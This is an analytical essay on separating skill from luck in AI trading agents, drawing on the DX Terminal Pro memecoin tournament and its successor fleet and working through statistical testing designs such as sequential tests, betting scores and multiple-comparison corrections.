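Assuming the logarithms of the returns followed a bell curve, the median and the share of profitable accounts give a rough estimate of about 0.05 tenfold returns among 3,505 accounts, or one in every 20 tournaments of this size. Memecoins tend to produce more extreme winners than such a curve predicts, so the real number could easily be higher. The curve also implies an average return of 0.64 times the stake, well below the 0.92 in the totals. Either the winners did better than the curve predicts, or large accounts held up better than small ones.

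The missing figure should be recoverable, since the trades are on a public blockchain. MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026) also mentions a public leaderboard that ranked the agents during the tournament.

### How fees reduce the number of lucky passes

In a fair game, the one-in-ten bound would allow an average of at most about 350 tenfold returns among 3,505 accounts. Fees make the game worse than fair. An agent keeps 97.7% of its balance each time it swaps all of it, so its expected balance after n swaps is 0.977ⁿ times its stake. After thirty swaps, the expected balance is about half the stake, so the agent's highest possible chance of a tenfold return falls from 10% to about 5%.

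| Swaps of the whole balance | Expected balance, as a share of the stake | Most tenfold returns by luck, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 350 |
| 2 | 95% | 335 |
| 10 | 79% | 278 |
| 30 | 50% | 174 |
| 100 | 10% | 34 |

*For 3,505 accounts with no edge before fees.*

Thirty such swaps would match the median loss almost exactly, but the average account traded much less than that. The agents made roughly 300,000 trades, or about 86 per account, but these totaled only about $20 million. DXRG (2026) reported in a press release that deposits were more than $6.1 million just after trading began. Total trading was therefore at most 3.3 times total deposits, and fees of about $460,000 were at most 7.5% of deposits.

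Fees could explain much of the 8% of ether that owners did not withdraw, but not why the median account lost half its stake, unless small accounts traded far more relative to their size. The rest of the losers' money presumably went to other accounts or stayed in the pools. In a closed market, an agent can sell at a profit only if others have bought after it.

The sliders allowed ruinous trading. At the highest activity setting, agents traded on 16.8% of their turns, compared with 2.8% at the lowest. An agent that ran for the whole tournament had more than 6,000 turns, so at the highest setting it would make about 1,000 trades. The largest trade size was about 95% of the available ether. With both sliders at the maximum, fees alone would use up nearly the whole stake.

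Owners may also have had a reason to trade other than profit. According to a review by MEXC, participants later received free coins, with 80% of the weighting based on how much their accounts had traded. Neither paper mentions this, and the review is not very reliable, since it gives the number of memecoins as 16, which was only the original plan. If owners expected the free coins, some of the overtrading was their choice and not the model's mistake.

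### Herding among copies of one model

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a coin called FEET within one hour. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute. The agents could not communicate, but they all ran on the same model and read the same market data. Each purchase also raised the trading volume and momentum that other agents saw on their next turn.

The agents sold together too. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten accounts sold the same coin within ten minutes. In the largest, agents made 438 sales of a coin called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. The researchers think the shared model and prompt probably made the herding worse, but they did not isolate a cause, and human speculators also chase rising prices.

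The 3,505 accounts were therefore far from 3,505 independent trials. Herding makes the number of lucky passes much harder to predict, though it does not change the average. If each agent had an independent 10% chance of passing, between 300 and 400 would nearly always pass, whereas agents that all copied one bet would pass or fail together.

Agents that bought the same coin in the tournament could not all win, because their purchases pushed up the price and their sales would bring it down. Of 908 accounts that had bought on launch day, 82 still held the coin at a later count, and 89% of those were losing money on it. The 89% excludes the 826 accounts that had already sold, some perhaps at a good profit.

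Barton and colleagues also found signs of variety. About 93% of trades were in a coin that agents both bought and sold within the same five-minute period. They attribute this to the owners' different settings, strategies and existing holdings. But the agents made about 50 trades every five minutes. If these were spread evenly over 12 coins, and each was randomly a purchase or a sale, the figure would already be about 87%, and it would rise as coins dropped out.

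Over the 21 days, the accounts' holdings became more alike. For an average pair of accounts, the coins both held rose from 30% to 47% of the coins either held. Some of that increase was unavoidable because fewer coins were left to choose from.

### Groups of owners who did better

The April paper highlights the success of 87 owners who never chatted with their agents and used only the sliders and the strategy page. Of these owners, 41% made a profit. The paper does not give the rate for all accounts, 16.2%, which appeared five months later.

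About 36 of the 87 accounts made a profit, compared with about 14 expected at the overall rate. The accounts were not independent, and Barton and colleagues chose this group because it had the highest rate of any active group. They do not state how many groups they compared. If the accounts had been independent and the group had been named in advance, luck would produce a gap that large less than once in a million attempts. But if herding left the 87 accounts with only as much information as ten independent ones, four or more of the ten would make a profit about 6% of the time, and a researcher who looked at 20 such groups would have a 73% chance of finding at least one with that result.

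Even if the difference is real, it would not by itself show that sliders work better than chat. The researchers warn that owners were not randomly assigned to groups. Those who skipped the chat might have been more experienced, or might have set their agents to trade less and so paid lower fees.

The other well-known result concerns how owners worded their instructions. According to the April paper, owners who specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as owners who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The September paper gives the same 4.2 for owners who wrote "concrete, numeric instructions", but compares them with "the median". If that means the overall rate of 16.2%, 68% of these owners made a profit, which contradicts the earlier statement that 41% was the highest rate of any active group. The April version is more plausible. It implies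 that at most about 10% of the owners with vague instructions made a profit. Neither paper gives the sizes of the two groups, so readers can't calculate how easily luck could produce the difference.

Accounts with mainly Chinese instructions made a profit more often than accounts with mainly English ones. This may be because Qwen handles Chinese better, but the two groups also differed in how active they were and how specific their strategies were.

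All three patterns are reasonable things to test in a new experiment. DXRG could give a randomly chosen half of the accounts numeric exit rules and the other half a vague request, and decide beforehand to compare only those two groups.

### The successor fleet

DXRG's next system let users create agents that traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. From 8 June to 15 August 2026 it ran between 500 and 599 agents in total, with about 100 active at a time. Most traded simulated $10,000 accounts at live prices, and a few used real money. Nearly all the active agents ran on another Qwen model.

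The agents had lost $217,000 by 26 July, nearly all of it simulated. Without fees they would still have lost $148,000, so fees account for only about a third of the loss. Losses from real trading would probably have been larger, because the simulation left out funding payments and the effect of each trade on the price, and it liquidated positions later than the exchange would have.

Barton and colleagues compared the agents with private individuals trading on the same exchange.

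| | DXRG's agents | Private traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made a profit (4 days) | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit (1 week) | 15% | 53% |
| Trades that bet on rising prices | about 78% | about 60% |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The first row is based on 353 trades the agents made over four days. Trades made on the same day share the same market, and Barton and colleagues warn that treating them as independent makes error margins about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, chance could explain the gap between 41% and 50%. The agents also bet on rising prices more often, so a few days of falling prices would hurt them more. The private traders came from a leaderboard and had between $1,000 and $100,000, so the sample may have excluded people who had already lost nearly everything.

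The evidence against a lasting edge is stronger. An agent's ranking in one period was almost unrelated to its ranking in the next, with a correlation of 0.018. The researchers also divided the agents by strategy type, prompt and starting group, and found no group with a reliably positive return. They had earlier claimed that two groups were the only profitable ones, but withdrew both claims after checking which days each group had traded on.

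They also measured luck directly. Groups of agents with exactly the same prompt ended about $3,500 apart. In another check, two identical agents traded on schedules 15 minutes apart, and one made $21 while the other lost $88. A second pair ended at +$17 and −$38, and a third at +$9 and −$75.

Risk depended heavily on the owners' settings. The median leverage was five in both calm and volatile markets, and each step up on the risk slider added about 0.4 to leverage. Trend-following agents with the frequency slider at its maximum held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had none in 411 positions.

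The display also affected what agents bought. Agents saw a short list of coins that included the three biggest gainers, and they bought the third-biggest gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. The difference between third and fourth place is usually trivial, so the list almost certainly caused the extra purchases. A similar effect might explain some of the herding in the tournament, where every agent saw the same coins.

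### Replaying 416 decisions with three models

DXRG also tested whether a different model would have traded better. It saved 416 situations that its agents had faced over seven days and gave each one to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. It scored each choice by how far its result fell short of the best result available. All three models had an average gap of about 2.6%, and the differences between them were well within the range of chance.

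This comparison is fairer than a contest in which each model has one account, because every model faces the same situations. But it cannot rank the models, because none of them beat chance. When the models had to make a trade, their picks ranked between the 49th and 51st percentiles of the available choices, and random picks would average the 50th. The test could miss a real difference in ability if hourly price moves in these markets are close to unpredictable. Replaying a decision also does not show what a model would earn over weeks of live trading.

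The models differed in consistency. DXRG repeated 280 of the forced choices three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its trade in 35% of them, and the Qwen models in 90–95%. The changes made no measurable difference to the quality of the picks. An owner who restarted a Qwen agent in the same market would probably see quite different trades and a different profit or loss, with no change in the agent's skill. The models' prices differed far more than their results. The full set of 416 decisions cost $8.25 with the cheaper Qwen model and $203.61 with Claude.

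## How many attempts separate skill from luck

DX Terminal Pro ran 3,505 accounts, but they all traded the same coins in the same three weeks, and each had only one attempt. To find out whether a particular agent has skill, a tester has to let it try several times. The number of attempts needed depends on how often an agent would pass by luck and how often a skilled agent would pass.

The tester can assume that an agent with no edge passes 10% of the time, the most that the one-in-ten bound allows. Most such agents will pass less often, so the assumption is cautious. The tester also has to decide what pass rate for a skilled agent is worth detecting.

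### A fixed number of attempts

Suppose a skilled agent would pass half the time. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of calling a no-edge agent skilled (a false alarm) and at least an 80% chance of recognising the skilled one (the test's power). Eight attempts with a pass mark of three achieve both. If the attempts are independent, a no-edge agent has these chances of falling short:

- no passes: 0.9⁸ = 43.0%
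- exactly one pass: 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ = 38.3%
- exactly two passes: 28 × 0.1² × 0.9⁶ = 14.9%

There are 28 ways to choose two attempts out of eight. For a no-edge agent, the chances of zero, one and two passes add up to 96.2%, so it gets three or more passes 3.8% of the time. For the skilled agent, all 256 sequences of passes and failures are equally likely, and only 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 of them contain fewer than three passes, so it gets three or more 86% of the time. With seven attempts, that falls to 77%, which is too low.

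At $100,000 an attempt, the tester has to put up $800,000. If the agent has no edge and makes fair bets, the tester gets this money back on average, but an agent that bets all or nothing has a 43% chance of losing all of it.

| Skilled agent's pass rate | Attempts | Passes needed | False alarms | Power | Total stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 3 | 3.8% | 86% | $800,000 |
| 30% | 25 | 6 | 3.3% | 81% | $2.5 million |
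| 20% | 78 | 13 | 4.5% | 81% | $7.8 million |

An agent that passes 20% of the time at least doubles its owner's money per attempt on average, which would be an extraordinary edge for a test lasting a few months. Yet the tester needs 78 attempts to distinguish it from a lucky gambler. Slightly looser standards, with a 5.7% false alarm rate and 78% power, would reduce that to 65 attempts, of which the agent must pass at least 11.

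Cancer researchers face the same problem when they test whether a new drug shrinks tumours more often than some low rate. *The PACOVAR-trial*, a study of a drug combination for ovarian cancer, compared a response rate of at most 10% with one of at least 30%. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) covers such trials using exact binomial probabilities, as in the calculation above, because the usual bell-curve approximation can give anomalous results.

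Adding an attempt can lower a skilled agent's chance of passing the test, which *A discussion of an issue relating to sample sizes* (2013) traces to the fact that successes come in whole numbers. With nine attempts instead of eight, an agent with no edge would succeed at least three times 5.3% of the time, so the tester would have to require four successes. The skilled agent's chance of passing would then drop from 86% to 75%. A tester should therefore calculate the exact figures before adding an attempt.

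A finished test also has a p-value, the highest chance that an agent with no edge would do at least as well. One pass in one attempt has a p-value of 0.10, and two passes in two attempts have a p-value of 0.01. One pass in two attempts has a p-value of 0.19, so it is weaker evidence than one pass in one attempt.

### Stopping early

Suppose a tester calculates the p-value after every attempt, for up to 25 attempts, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%. The tester would call an agent with no edge skilled about 10% of the time, because each check is another chance for a false positive.

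The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. After each attempt, the tester updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far for a skilled agent divided by their probability for an agent with no edge. If the skilled agent passes 30% of the time and the no-edge agent 10%, each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each failure multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. For 5% false alarms and 80% power, Wald's rule is to declare skill when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16 and to give up when it falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

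Three straight passes give a ratio of 27, so they settle the matter in the agent's favour. Seven straight failures give 0.17 and settle it the other way. Mixed results take longer:

| Passes so far | Declare skill if the agent gets there by attempt | Give up if the agent has no more by attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7 |
| 1 | – | 12 |
| 2 | – | 17 |
| 3 | 5 | 23 |
| 4 | 10 | 28 |
| 5 | 15 | 34 |

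This test takes about 13 attempts on average for an agent with no edge and 15 for a skilled one, compared with 25 for the fixed design. An unlucky tester may still need more than 25. The test's false-alarm rate is about 4%, because the ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it.

A tester who only wants to avoid wasting money on hopeless agents can use Edmund Gehan's simpler rule, described in *Re-formulating Gehan’s design as a flexible two-stage single-arm trial*. The tester picks enough opening attempts that a good agent would be unlikely to fail them all, and stops if the agent being tested fails every one. An agent with a 30% pass rate fails nine times in a row only 4% of the time, so nine straight failures are a good reason to stop.

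Seven failures in a row don't prove that an agent has no skill. An agent that passes 30% of its attempts will fail the first seven 8% of the time, and one that passes 15% will do so 32% of the time.

### Money as a measure of evidence

*Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) proposed a measure of evidence that suits a tenfold test well. To test a claim about probabilities, a sceptic bets at the odds the claim implies. If the claim is correct, the sceptic has no edge and is unlikely to win much. The factor by which the sceptic multiplies the money therefore directly measures the evidence against the claim. Shafer calls this factor the betting score, and *What is Game-Theoretic Statistics?* (Shafer, 2025) uses the more common name, e-value.

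An agent that passes a tenfold test earns a betting score of 10 against the claim that the market offers it no better than fair odds. Shafer suggests that a score of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive, so a tenfold return is modest evidence. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) calls a gambler's 16-fold gain at a casino reasonable evidence. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), which applies betting tests to brain recordings, requires a score of 20 for the usual 5% significance level.

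A betting score is also a likelihood ratio. An agent that always passes is ten times as likely to pass as one that passes 10% of the time by luck, which gives the score of 10. But a more realistic skilled agent, with a 30% pass rate, is only three times as likely to pass, so one success is weaker evidence of skill than the tenfold return suggests.

The score is valid only if the test meets two conditions from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024): no strategy should systematically make money when the claim is true, and some strategy should when it is false. A rising market violates the first condition. If the tester is unsure how likely a pass is by luck alone, the solution in *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) is to calculate the score under each possibility and use the lowest. For example, an unskilled agent exposed to a rising share market could have up to a 19% chance of a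 tenfold return within a year. A pass would then score only 1/0.19, or about 5.

Debt also distorts the score. *Testing by Betting while Borrowing and Bargaining* (2024) notes that the standard theory forbids betting more than one has, and looks for rules that still work when the bettor borrows. If the tester knows the most an agent can owe, one way to correct for debt is to add that amount to both the opening and the final balance. An agent that turns $100,000 into $1 million, but could have ended up owing $800,000, then scores $1.8 million/$900,000, or 2. This agrees with the earlier example, in which an agent that bet borrowed money on a fair coin passed half the time.

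### Why a winner chosen afterwards scores nothing

The bettor has to declare the bet before seeing the outcome. Shafer gives the example of a scientist who tests 20 chemicals and finds one with an effect at the 5% level. In betting terms, she risked $1 on each test, lost the first 19 and collected $20 on the last. She began and finished with $20, so her score is 1, which is no evidence of an effect.

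If ten agents each stake $100,000 and one of them makes $1 million while the rest lose everything, the score for the whole group is also 1. If the other nine had each finished with $80,000, the total would be $1.72 million and the score would be 1.72. Shafer similarly argues that a score of 1 would be unfair to the scientist if her first 19 experiments had been promising.

The trader Larry Williams finished the 1987 championship with about 115 times his stake, which would be strong evidence of skill if he had been the only entrant. If he was one of 100 entrants with equal stakes, his result alone brings the group's score to 1.15, and whatever money the others had left adds to that. His September peak of 204 times his stake doesn't count as his score because he kept trading after it.

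Betting scores allow a tester to keep going when a result looks promising. The scores multiply if the agent stakes everything again, so two tenfold returns in a row give a score of 100. A p-value calculated afterwards deserves less credit, since nobody bet at those odds. Shafer suggests converting a p-value to a betting score with the formula 1/√p − 1, which turns 0.10 into 2.2 and 0.01 into 9.

*There are natural scores* (2021), a reply to Shafer, objects that infinitely many betting scores are possible and that researchers need a reason to choose one, based on their study's aims. Shafer admits that any conversion from p-values is arbitrary. In a tenfold test, the agent's bank balance is a natural score, but even this depends on how the tester arranges the stakes. An agent that passes six of 25 separate attempts and loses everything in the others turns $2.5 million into $6 million, a score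 of 2.4. For the same results, Wald's likelihood ratio is 6.2 and the p-value is 0.03.

### Correcting for many entrants

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for many entrants, multiplies each p-value by the number of entrants. If ten agents enter and one passes its only attempt, its corrected p-value is 1. With 20 entrants, a p-value must be below 0.25% to stay below 5% after the correction, so every agent needs more attempts. The table assumes that a skilled agent passes half the time.

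| Entrants | Attempts for each agent | Passes needed | Stakes for all entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | $800,000 |
| 20 | 15 | 6 | $30 million |
| 1,000 | 26 | 11 | $2.6 billion |

The number of attempts each agent needs rises slowly as the number of agents grows, but the total reaches 26,000 for 1,000 agents. A tester can avoid most of these by giving each agent one attempt and retesting only those that pass. If 100 pass, and their first results don't count towards the second round, the tester has to correct that round for 100 entrants instead of 1,000. Each agent then needs eight passes in 19 attempts to show skill. The two rounds take 2,900 attempts in total, but the first eliminates half the skilled agents.

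Bonferroni's correction aims to avoid even one false alarm, which is appropriate when a developer wants to announce a single winner. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, compared it with two less severe methods. Holm's method multiplies the lowest of six p-values by 6, the next by 5 and so on, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. The third method, by Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli, controls the false discovery rate, the average share of the declared winners that were merely lucky. Harvey and Liu used six trading strategies as an example:

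| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | **0.030** | **0.030** | **0.050** |
| 0.009 | 0.054 | **0.045** | **0.050** |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | **0.050** |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | **0.050** |
| 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 0.060 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

*Bold values are below 5% before rounding.*

Five of the six strategies look significant without a correction. One remains significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four when controlling the false discovery rate. Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense for choosing a group of agents to test further, where including one or two that were just lucky would do little harm.

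Even a few uncounted failures can undermine these corrections. Harvey and Liu cite a calculation by Marcos López de Prado and his coauthors showing that seven trials of strategies with no edge are enough to produce a two-year Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) above 1. A developer who tried seven prompts and reported only the best could likewise show an impressive record even if the agent had no skill.

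Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, addressed this problem by comparing an agent's Sharpe ratio with the best one that luck should produce among N trials. That benchmark is approximately

s × [0.423 × Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z(1 − 1/(eN))],

where s is the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios, e is about 2.718, and Z(x) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability x. Over three months, chance alone gives annual Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of about 2. With 25 independent agents, the expression in brackets is also about 2, so the best no-edge agent should have a Sharpe ratio of about 4.

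The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that luck would produce a smaller excess over this benchmark, corrected for returns that aren't normally distributed. Suppose the best of the 25 agents has a Sharpe ratio of 5. If it were the only agent tested, it would beat more than 99% of agents with no edge. Correcting for 25 trials lowers that figure to about 69%, which is far from convincing.

### When attempts resemble each other

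The calculations so far treat attempts as independent, but copies of one model can buy the same coin at the same time, as they did in DX Terminal Pro. If N attempts have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.2, 25 agents count as 25/5.8, or about 4, independent agents. Adding more copies hardly helps, since even a million would count as only 5.

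The pass mark of six in 25 is therefore unsafe if all the attempts happen in the same quarter. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated passes and failures, a correlation of 0.2 raises the false-alarm rate from 3.3% to about 16%. Spreading the attempts over time helps more than adding copies. If results from different quarters are unrelated, five attempts in each of five quarters are equivalent to about 14 independent attempts.

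The same formula can't be used to correct the best score among many entrants. If the 25 agents' returns have a correlation of 0.2, the best of them looks about as good, on average, as the best of 16 independent agents. A tester who entered the formula's result of about 4 as the number of trials in the deflated Sharpe ratio would correct too little. When in doubt, it is safer to assume a low number of independent agents when judging a group's average and to use the full number of entrants when judging its winner.

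### What daily returns add

A pass/fail score leaves out most of what happened during an attempt. An agent that reaches $950,000 through hundreds of small, profitable trades fails, while one that wins a single bet at nine to one passes. Evaluators can distinguish the two by looking at their daily returns.

The t-statistic of an agent's average return, which is the average divided by its standard error, has a simple link to the Sharpe ratio:

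t = Sharpe ratio × √years.

The usual threshold for significance is a t-statistic of about 2. The t-statistic is roughly the annualized Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so an agent tested for three months needs a Sharpe ratio of about 4 to reach it.

| Length of record | Sharpe ratio that gives t = 2 | True Sharpe ratio for an 80% chance of reaching t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
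| 3 months | 4 | 5.7 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2.8 |
| 4 years | 1 | 1.4 |
| 25 years | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last column is higher because an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of exactly 4 is lucky in half of its quarters and unlucky in the rest.

Daily returns separate skill from luck faster than repeated tenfold tests do. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 2 can pass a three-month tenfold test at most 39% of the time. To detect that rate with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a tester needs 13 attempts, with at least four passes counting as evidence of skill. This takes more than three years if the attempts run one after another. With daily returns, the tester can meet the same standards in about a year and a half. The agent also doesn't need to gamble, because its Sharpe ratio is the same whether its positions are large or small.

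The formula assumes that returns follow a bell curve and that no single day matters much. Agents in a tenfold test have good reason to trade in ways that violate these assumptions. Suppose an agent earns nothing on 62 of the 63 trading days in a quarter and 900% on the other, which multiplies its money tenfold. Its t-statistic is exactly 1, and it would be the same if the one gain had been 1%, because a larger gain raises the average and the standard error in the same proportion.

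Hidden losses are more dangerous because a short test can miss them. Suppose an agent sells insurance against a crash. On most days it earns about 0.1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1%, but about one day in 250 it loses 25% of its money. The gains and losses cancel out, so it has no edge. Yet it has a 78% chance of getting through a quarter without a crash, and its Sharpe ratio would then be about 16. Harvey and Liu give the same warning about strategies that resemble options. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, lists the shape of the returns among the inputs to the deflated Sharpe ratio, but no formula can recover a crash that isn't in the record, so the tester has to look at the agent's positions.

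### A protocol for a tenfold test

A tester could put these points into practice as follows.

1. **Register the entrants.** Before the start, the tester publishes each agent's model, prompt and tools, together with the number of attempts and the pass mark. Any agent that enters later belongs to a new test.
2. **Fix the stake and the deadline.** Every attempt gets the same sum and the same time. The rules state whether touching $1 million is enough, and the final balance includes unpaid debts and excludes gifts from the owner.
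3. **Forbid restarts.** An agent that loses its money has failed. If software faults are to be an exception, the tester defines them in advance and applies the rule to winning runs too.
4. **Publish every result.** Final balances are more useful than a list of passes, because they allow readers to calculate a betting score for the whole group.
5. **Run control agents.** Some controls choose at random from the same markets, and others gamble boldly for the target. If six or more of 25 independent bold gamblers pass, the tester should suspect a rising market, a loan that nobody counted or an error in the scoring.
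6. **Record the risks.** The tester keeps daily balances, the largest position, the highest leverage and the share of profit that came from the best trade.

Wang's benchmark for trading agents shows how to make the record hard to fake. Each entry contains the agent's settings and every reply from the model, and anyone who replays them must get the same return. Wang replayed all 91 runs in the study and recovered every trade. Replaying works here because historical prices stay fixed, but a tester can't replay the customers of an online shop.

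### Ventures that happen only once

In Suleyman's original test, the agent had to build a retail business, which is hard to repeat. Twenty-five three-month attempts run one after another would take more than six years, and the model would be obsolete long before the end. If 25 copies ran at once, they might choose similar products and compete for the same customers. Each would also need manufacturers, warehouses and people to deal with them, so the $2.5 million in stakes would be only part of the cost.

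The objection is a good one, but the figure of 25 attempts assumes that an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. Unskilled shops probably succeed much less often than gamblers. If only 1% of them made a tenfold return, the tester could give an agent five attempts and require one success. An agent without skill would pass this test 4.9% of the time, and an agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt would pass 83% of the time. The 1% rate would be hard to prove. Even if 298 control shops all failed, the true rate could still be slightly above 1% at 95% confidence. Records of existing small online shops might be a cheaper source of evidence, as long as they included the shops that closed.

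A tester can also examine the agent's decisions instead of its final balance. Wang's agents made 9,101 purchases and sales. In the five trading days after each one, the agents' choices trailed the market by an average of 0.10% (95% interval −0.30% to +0.09%). An average edge of 0.3% a trade would very probably have shown up in so many decisions, though a single run's return was far too noisy to reveal it.

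Decision logs need a comparison group too. Twenty trading days after a trade, the shares that Wang's agents had bought were ahead of the market by 1.01% on average, and the shares they had sold were ahead by 0.94%. Both groups did well because of the survivorship bias in Wang's list of companies, so the purchases alone would have made the agents look skilled.

An agent running a business could record a forecast before each decision, such as the chance that a new product will sell 100 units in a month. Shafer describes testing a weather forecaster by betting against each day's forecast with whatever money remains. A tester could likewise use the agent's forecasts to bet against those of a simple sales formula. Suppose the formula gives a product a 30% chance of success and the agent gives it 60%. The agent's betting score doubles if the product succeeds and falls by 43% if it doesn't. If the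 agent is right about such products, its score typically rises from 1 to 20 after about 16 forecasts, which one busy shop could produce in a few months.

Such a score would show that the agent forecasts sales better than the formula, but a weak formula would be easy to beat. People who review the other decisions should see the logs without the results, because almost any choice looks wise once they know that the shop made $1 million. A venture's success may also depend mostly on the choice of product, which the agent makes only once. Hundreds of sound decisions about prices and advertising are therefore weak evidence of whether it could choose another successful product.
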